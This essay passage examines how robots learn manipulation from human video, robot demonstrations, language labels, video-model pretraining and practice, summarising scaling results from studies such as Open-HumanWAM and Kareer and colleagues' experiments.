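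Sergey Levine made a more general case against substitutes in his 2025 essay "Sporks of AGI". Before a robot can learn from a film of a person, a developer has to decide which robot movement corresponds to each hand movement. Only behaviour that works for both the person and the robot is useful. A person may steady the kettle's lid with a thumb, for example, which a two-fingered gripper can't do. A more powerful model also gets better at telling people from robots, so it can learn separate behaviour for each and transfer less from one to the other. Developers could hide the differences, but that would also hide information the model needs. Levine therefore recommends using substitutes to supplement real robot data, not to replace it. One reader replied beneath the essay that everyone prefers real data, and that the useful question is how much of it a robot needs.

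### More hours of human video

Controlled experiments have started to answer that question. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on either 5,000 hours of first-person film of people or 5,000 hours of robot recordings. They then gave both versions the same 1,500 robot demonstrations and measured the error in predicting a robot's movements. On the demonstrated tasks, the errors were similar, at 0.0067 after human film and 0.0071 after robot recordings. On 25 new tasks, the error after human film fell from 0.0234 with 100 hours to 0.0204 with 5,000, while the error after robot recordings stayed near 0.025 regardless of the number of hours.

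People also move faster and pause less than robots. In the 100-hour sets, the human film contained about 45,000 separate actions and the robot recordings only 8,000, so matching the hours favoured the film. Ma and colleagues also tested real robots with unfamiliar objects. The success rate was 90% with human film and 0% without, but the 0% came from a model that had no such training at all, not from one trained on robot recordings, although the paper's abstract suggests otherwise.

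Much of the same group then measured completed tasks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, trained models on up to 50,000 hours of human film, followed by 50 demonstrations of each of 50 tasks by a simulated two-armed robot. On the scenes used in the demonstrations, the success rate stayed near 88% with or without the film. On altered scenes it rose steadily, in percent:

| Hours of human film | New backgrounds | New backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table height |
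|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.2 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 49.1 | 21.5 |
| 5,000 | 62.4 | 32.2 |
| 50,000 | 73.2 | 42.9 |

The results roughly fit

success = a + b log₁₀(hours)

so each tenfold increase in film brings about the same number of points. In the hardest condition it brought about 8, and at that rate, reaching 90% would take nearly a million times as much film. Other changes were much cheaper. With wrist cameras, a little more human film and longer training on the demonstrations, the 50,000-hour model reached 68.9%.

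Human film also reduced the need for robot data. In tests with new backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of film and five demonstrations per task beat one trained on 50 demonstrations and no film. This weakens Goldberg's assumption that robots need a dataset as large as a language model's.

Other groups have found similar trends. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that prediction error followed an almost perfect logarithmic trend between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of human film, and that lower error went with better performance on real robots. *Motus2* (2026) reports the trend for stereo film, but only for prediction error. The relative value of human and robot data is less settled. In *HumanNet* (2026), a model needed 1,000 hours of human film to match or slightly beat one trained on 100 hours of robot recordings.

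The equal-modality view's prediction of steady gains has therefore held for human video, at least up to 50,000 hours. It has held less well for robot recordings, probably because collectors repeat a few tasks in a few rooms. In 2024, Fanqi Lin and colleagues found that robots performed better in new places as their training data covered more places and objects, but that more demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping.

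These results provide little evidence about touch. *Open-HumanWAM* represents each hand by eight numbers, three for position, four for orientation and one for how far it is open, with none for force. The real-robot tests included folding towels and stacking paper cups, and Brooks accepts that robots can fold towels without a sense of touch.

### A few hours of film for a new task

Kareer and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn something that appeared only in human film. They gave π0.5 three to five hours of film for each of four tasks, along with robot data for the most similar tasks:

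| Task | Robot data only | With human film |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing unfamiliar objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The robots could already pick up eggs and place them in cartons, so the film mostly taught the egg-sorting robot where each egg should go.

Video of people helped only if the model had already trained on varied robot data. Models trained only on web text and pictures, or on a quarter of the available variety of robot data, gained nothing from it. As the variety increased, the model's internal representations of human and robot scenes became more alike. This counts against the expectation of Levine, who co-wrote the paper, that stronger models will separate the two, although the evidence is a two-dimensional plot that can distort distances.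 The study fits his recommendation to use video as a supplement, since half of the final training data still came from robots.

### Labels in words and labels in numbers

Ma and colleagues tested whether unlabeled video is enough by training two models on the same 1,000 hours of footage. One model predicted only the next frames, while the other also predicted the position of the person's hands for about half of the footage. With new backgrounds, the first model later succeeded in 13.0% of attempts and the second in 34.8%. Longer training on frames alone brought almost no improvement.

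This is a problem for anyone who expects raw video to be enough, but it doesn't show that robots need human explanations. Tracking equipment supplied the hand positions, and nobody had to interpret them. Both models also received written descriptions of the film, so the experiment doesn't test learning without language.

Adding words to existing recordings has brought smaller gains. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) describes a system that labelled more than a million robot videos in several ways and trained a small model to choose a description for each new task. Success on a simulated kitchen benchmark rose by 5 percentage points without any new demonstrations. No one kind of description was best for every task.

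Most robot data comes with only a short name for the whole task. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) points out that this name gives little guidance for individual movements. The paper labels each demonstration at three levels: the full task (making a fruit bowl), subtasks (moving the apple), and single actions such as a reach or a grasp.

The processed-text view's prediction about robots has only partly held. Descriptions in words help, but robots have improved even though people haven't explained everything, and hand positions seem to matter more than descriptions for movement itself. The effects of descriptions and hand positions were measured on different benchmarks, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

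### Starting from a video model

The *Open-HumanWAM* policies start from Wan2.2, a video generator, instead of a language model. Given a camera image and an instruction, the 50,000-hour version generates the next moments of video and then the movements that would produce them. Ma and colleagues collected success rates for policies of both kinds on two simulated benchmarks, in percent:

| Policy | Starting point | RoboTwin, familiar scenes | RoboTwin, altered scenes | RoboDojo, average |
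|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | Vision-language model | 68.0 | 20.9 | 6.5 |
| π0.5 | Vision-language model | 70.7 | 46.0 | 7.1 |
| OpenWAM-α | Video model | 89.4 | 48.7 | 12.4 |
| HumanWAM-Vanilla | Video model | 92.1 | 68.9 | 14.2 |

Video models did better in this comparison, but the policies also differed in training data and design. The best vision-language policy scored 69.4% on RoboTwin's altered scenes, and another vision-language policy had the highest RoboDojo average, 18.0%. Video is a workable starting point for movement, but it still draws on language, because Wan2.2 learned from captioned film.

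The low RoboDojo scores are also a reason for caution about the high RoboTwin scores. HumanWAM-Vanilla succeeded 1.5% of the time on RoboDojo tasks that it hadn't practised and that depended on open-ended instructions. The group later trained a model on human and robot data together. In tests on real robots, adding 45,900 hours of human video to a fixed set of robot recordings raised the model's success rate from 20.0% to 30.5% on 20 tasks for which it had no demonstrations.

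### Learning by practice

Walking is the best example of a physical skill that robots have learned by trial and error. In 2020 Joonho Lee and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in simulation, rewarding it for moving as commanded, and it then walked through mud, snow and undergrowth it had never encountered. It learned to place its feet without instructions from text, though people designed the simulator and the rewards. Goldberg notes that simulation is much less reliable for handling objects.

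The clearest comparison of practice and imitation for handling objects comes from a 2024 study by Jianlan Luo and colleagues at Berkeley, in which real robots practised tasks such as assembling parts. After one to two and a half hours of practice per task, the robots succeeded about twice as often as robots trained only to imitate, and finished in little more than half the time. But a person corrected their mistakes during practice, so the robots weren't learning entirely from their own experience.

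Physical Intelligence has applied the same idea to a general policy. According to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, the company uses reinforcement learning from experience to get beyond imitation. In November 2025 the company reported that practice had more than doubled how many tasks its robots completed per hour on some of its hardest jobs, such as making espresso. Levine, its co-founder, told Patel that he expected working robots to start improving themselves, and gave 2030 as his median estimate for robots that run a household without help.

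Results so far support the limits view's claim that practice can take a robot beyond what it learned by imitation. They give less support to its claim that practice is the main source of general skill. Luo and colleagues' robots practised one task at a time, while the largest measured gains in unfamiliar scenes came from video of people's hands.
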